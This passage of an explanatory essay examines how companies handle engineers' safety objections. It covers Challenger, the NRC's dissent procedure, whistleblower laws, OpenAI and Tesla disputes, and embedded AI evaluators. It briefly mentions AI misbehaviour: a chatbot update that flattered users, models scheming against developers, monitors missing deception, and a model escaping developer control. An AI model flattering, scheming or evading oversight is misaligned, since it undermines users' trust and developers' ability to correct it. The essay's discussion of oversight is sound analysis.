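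Release criteria are most useful if the company sets them before anyone knows what meeting the launch date will require. NASA had a list of conditions for launch, but the temperature of the booster joints wasn't on it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. His complaint was procedurally reasonable, and it shows how much harder it is to add a limit late. The launch director said that if a 53°F limit had been on the list, he would have followed it.

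Criteria can also be ambiguous. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, believed the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine", because so much propellant would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. A criterion can leave out the danger altogether, as OpenAI's tests did with flattery before the April 2025 update.

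Pay is the least studied of these mechanisms. Uber's milestone bonuses and Boeing's control over the salaries of its delegated staff drew criticism, but nobody seems to have measured what happens to objections when a company drops such incentives. In 2024 Boeing said it would base 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality. Most of that bonus had previously depended on financial results. Safety bonuses can also fail, because a bonus for having few reported problems rewards people for not reporting them. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, called 2010 its best year for safety and paid executives safety bonuses, although the rig had exploded that April and killed 11 people.

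### A dissent that managers must answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one of the most developed procedures for internal dissent. It gives employees one formal option before the agency makes a decision and another afterwards.

While a document is still a draft, any employee who worked on it can refuse to concur and give written reasons. Managers have to respond in writing before they issue the document, and the exchange goes on file. An employee who disagrees with a decision that the agency has already made can file a "differing professional opinion", which works as follows:

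1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a statement of the agency's position, why it is wrong and what could happen as a result.
2. A programme manager outside the employee's chain of command checks that the submission qualifies.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the decision. The employee can propose names for one of the seats.
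4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official, and can ask the agency to publish the file at the end.

Thiokol's engineers had nothing like this. Under the rule for drafts, Kilminster, the manager who signed the recommendation to launch, would have had to write down why he thought Boisjoly and Thompson were wrong and send NASA both his reasons and their objections. That would have made it harder for him to present the new advice as the company's agreed view.

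In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that key equipment would survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal. Still, Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had studied his objection, and outsiders could read both sides.

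The case also shows the procedure's limits. It took more than a year, and the plant kept running throughout, so a company couldn't use it to settle a dispute the night before a launch. The senior manager who decides may also run the office whose decision the employee is challenging. And the rules can't stop colleagues from seeing the employee as a troublemaker. A company that releases software every few weeks would need a much faster version, perhaps one in which a named person has two days to answer and the release waits until they do.

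### The driver assistance that Google gave up

In 2012 Google lent employees test cars for their commutes, equipped with a driver assistance system that could handle highway driving. The employees agreed to watch the road the whole time and knew that cameras in the car were recording them. They were nervous at first, but soon trusted the system too much. The cameras recorded people putting on makeup and using their phones, and one man turned around at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said in 2017 that another had fallen asleep for 27 minutes.

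Google abandoned its driver-assistance product and decided to build only cars that needed no driver. The decision delayed its entry into the market by years. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, while Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020.

The engineers' evidence was much harder to dismiss than Boisjoly's. The managers could watch a driver falling asleep on camera, so nobody had to estimate how likely that was. In Rasmussen's terms, the cameras had made the boundary visible while Google was still testing the product. Google had also looked for the problem by giving the cars to ordinary commuters as well as trained test drivers.

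But Google was under much less pressure than Thiokol or Uber. It had promised customers no date, and its advertising business could pay for years of research. Its leaders were also more interested in a car that could drive itself than in a better cruise control, so the evidence supported what they already wanted to do. Nobody is known to have argued for releasing the product anyway. The story also comes mainly from Google and Waymo, which have used it to explain why their approach is safer than Tesla's.

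## What can an engineer do when an objection is refused?

Few companies have a dissent procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. An engineer who loses an argument over safety can resign, stay and put the objection on record, or take it to the board, a regulator or the press.

An engineer gives up the least by staying in the job and putting the objection in a memo. A useful memo describes the fault and a test that would settle the dispute, goes to the person making the decision, and asks for a written answer. It probably won't stop the release, but if the product later fails, the decision-maker can't easily deny having known about the fault. The company holds the memo, though, and an engineer who forwards confidential files to a private account for protection may give it a lawful reason to fire them.

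A board can overrule the chief executive but may be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman after senior colleagues, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had complained about his honesty. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever left six months later. The complaints were about Altman's honesty more than any one product, but the outcome would give an engineer little encouragement to take an objection to the board.

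The law protects engineers best when they go to a regulator, but an investigation can take years, and the engineer may never learn what the regulator did about the warning. Going to a newspaper is faster but usually gives the engineer much weaker legal protection.

An engineer who resigns loses their salary, unvested shares and any further influence, but can choose when to leave and explain why. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes two departures that became public in the same week of February 2026. A researcher who quit over advertising in ChatGPT explained her "deep reservations" in the New York Times. OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

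### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Many of the decisions in these disputes were legal, so an engineer's protection often depends on whether the law also covers reports of decisions that are dangerous but break no law.

| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | Does a dangerous but lawful decision count? |
|---|---|---|---|
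| US vehicle safety law | Employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers, and also contractors for awards | Safety defects, breaches of safety standards, failures to report | Yes, if it leaves the vehicle unreasonably dangerous |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
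| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport safety and AI | Usually not, unless it defeats the purpose of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal law, security flaws, and failures to deal with a serious danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

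Under the American vehicle law, a car with a weak sensor can be defective even if it meets every standard, provided the design creates an unreasonable risk of a crash. An objection to a launch date or a shortened test programme is harder to bring under the law, because the engineer would have to connect it to a fault in the car or a failure to report one.

An informant can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, if these exceed $1 million. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, the informant must normally have used it first, but exceptions include a reasonable fear of retaliation. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, went to NHTSA in 2016 with evidence that the company was mishandling engine defects, and Hyundai fired him that year. In November 2021 the agency made its first award under the programme, paying him more than $24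 million, or 30% of the $81 million it had collected from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. He had waited five years, and would have received nothing if the case had ended in a recall without a fine.

If a carmaker punishes an employee for reporting a defect, the employee has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can go to federal court.

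SB 53 sets a much higher bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, so an objection can at least get past a supervisor who wants to suppress it. They must give the person who used the channel monthly updates and report to their directors every quarter.

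The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but EU law requires consumer products to be safe, so selling a dangerous one may be a breach even if no specific rule forbids its design.

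Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American AI bill in May 2025. It would close much of the gap that SB 53 leaves and bar companies from using employment contracts to take the protection away. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Agreements not to talk

A non-disclosure agreement forbids the signer to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if every fact in it is already public.

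Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and its documents let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox then published the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox responded by publishing company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. They still had to keep the company's confidential information secret.

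In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism.

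Their fourth and last request, the most contentious, was that companies should not punish employees who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. A company could fairly object that the employee would decide whether those routes had failed. The letter partly met this objection by accepting that companies may protect trade secrets and that employees should use an adequate internal route if one exists. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 later granted part of the second request, but not the fourth.

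### Lukasz Krupski's files

Lukasz Krupski, a service technician for Tesla in Norway, said he complained internally about safety, including to Musk, and that managers became hostile to him. He then found he could search far more of Tesla's internal data than his job required, and gave about 100 gigabytes of it to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. In May 2023 the newspaper reported that the files held more than 2,400 customer complaints about sudden acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking. They also contained guidance telling staff to give customers technical findings orally rather than in writing.

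Tesla's lawyers blamed a "disgruntled former employee". The company later told American authorities that two former employees had taken the data, which included personal information on more than 75,000 people, mostly current and former staff. It said it had sued both, that the lawsuits had led to the seizure of their devices, and that courts had barred them from using the data further.

Krupski lost his job and ended up in court. The public learned how many customers had complained, but a complaint doesn't establish a defect, and no recall is known to have resulted from the files. Krupski repaired cars and did not design Autopilot, so his leak is better evidence of what customers told Tesla than of what its engineers advised. The leak also exposed private details of thousands of colleagues uninvolved in the dispute. Someone who leaks only the documents about the danger has a much stronger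 legal and moral case.

### Javier Medrano's lawsuit

Medrano took his objection to his managers and then sued Tesla. His lawsuit, which came to light in July 2026, alleges that Tesla retaliated against him for warning that he alone was supervising 38 test-car operators in Houston. According to The Next Web, the operators belonged to what Tesla called its "Rodeo Team", whose drivers let the cars get into dangerous situations and stepped in at the last moment.

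Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* gives the fullest account of the complaint. Test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week. Medrano says he raised the staffing problem in February 2025 and that leadership responded with an ultimatum about his performance. In March he asked for time off. One of the cars was in a collision at 2:05am on 30 March. Medrano took the emergency call, but he was so short of sleep that he gave the operator unsafe guidance and later had "no recollection" of it. Tesla fired him on 1 May, days before a stock award was due to vest. The director of Autopilot reportedly blamed him for not delegating.

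These allegations come from one party, who is representing himself and now works for a competitor. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and no answer from the company appears to be public. It is also unclear what happened in the collision. Electrek writes that the test car hit a member of the public, while Kenney writes that another vehicle sideswiped the test car.

Some of the allegations would be easy to check. Medrano says that after firing him, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leads from Dallas. If so, Tesla apparently came to agree that the job was too big for one person, although it may have needed more managers anyway as it prepared to open its robotaxi service in Houston. His own account of the phone call also includes a possible reason for the firing that is unrelated to his warnings.

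He may struggle to find a law that covers his case. A staffing ratio is not obviously a vehicle defect, and if the 15-to-1 limit was only Tesla's own policy, exceeding it broke no law. To use the vehicle safety law, he had to complain to the Labor Department by 28 October 2025, and it is unclear whether he did. Texas otherwise lets employers fire people for almost any reason.

The court scheduled a pretrial conference for 19 November 2026, and its outcome does not appear to have been reported. The case might also move to private arbitration if Medrano signed an agreement to arbitrate, and the public may then never read Tesla's side. In February 2026 a federal judge sent another Tesla worker's retaliation claim, over complaints of racial discrimination, to arbitration because the worker had signed such an agreement, according to Law360's *Peloquin et al v. Tesla, Inc*.

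### Three researchers at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

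The researchers denied mishandling anything. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they alleged OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety committees, warning that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

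Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. But the dispute shows a gap in SB 53, which protects disclosures to the government and within the company but not to a private safety organisation. An employee who thinks only outside experts can understand a danger takes a serious risk by consulting them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, some outside experts have been allowed to work inside AI labs. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

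Altman had promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the access the company announced in November looks much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the pilot's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models and review selected tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but pays only Transluce's computing and workspace costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information,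 and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones many employees reportedly fear most. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the arrangement's publication terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

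The rule reasonably stops evaluators from publishing office gossip as a finding, but it also restricts the kind of information a dissenting engineer would have to offer. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of deception and that a manager refused to delay a release over it. Apollo could test the monitor and publish the fault, subject to redactions, but it could not publish the refusal on the engineer's word alone. The fault might then be fixed without any public record that the engineer was overruled.

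An engineer can raise technical questions with evaluators if the questions fall within the evaluators' assignment. Evaluators don't handle general complaints, and none of the published terms makes them responsible for protecting an employee who talks to them. After the October firings, some employees may want that protection in writing before they talk.

### Auditors by the end of the year

Six companies have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. The commitments are voluntary and come from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

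Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors, so it is too early to say whether an engineer could take an objection to an internal team or an auditor. An internal team would help if it reported to the board and could delay a release, and an auditor would help if staff could approach it in confidence. American law already requires the audit committee of a listed company to have a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. The new standards could copy that rule for safety, but nothing announced so far commits the companies to it.
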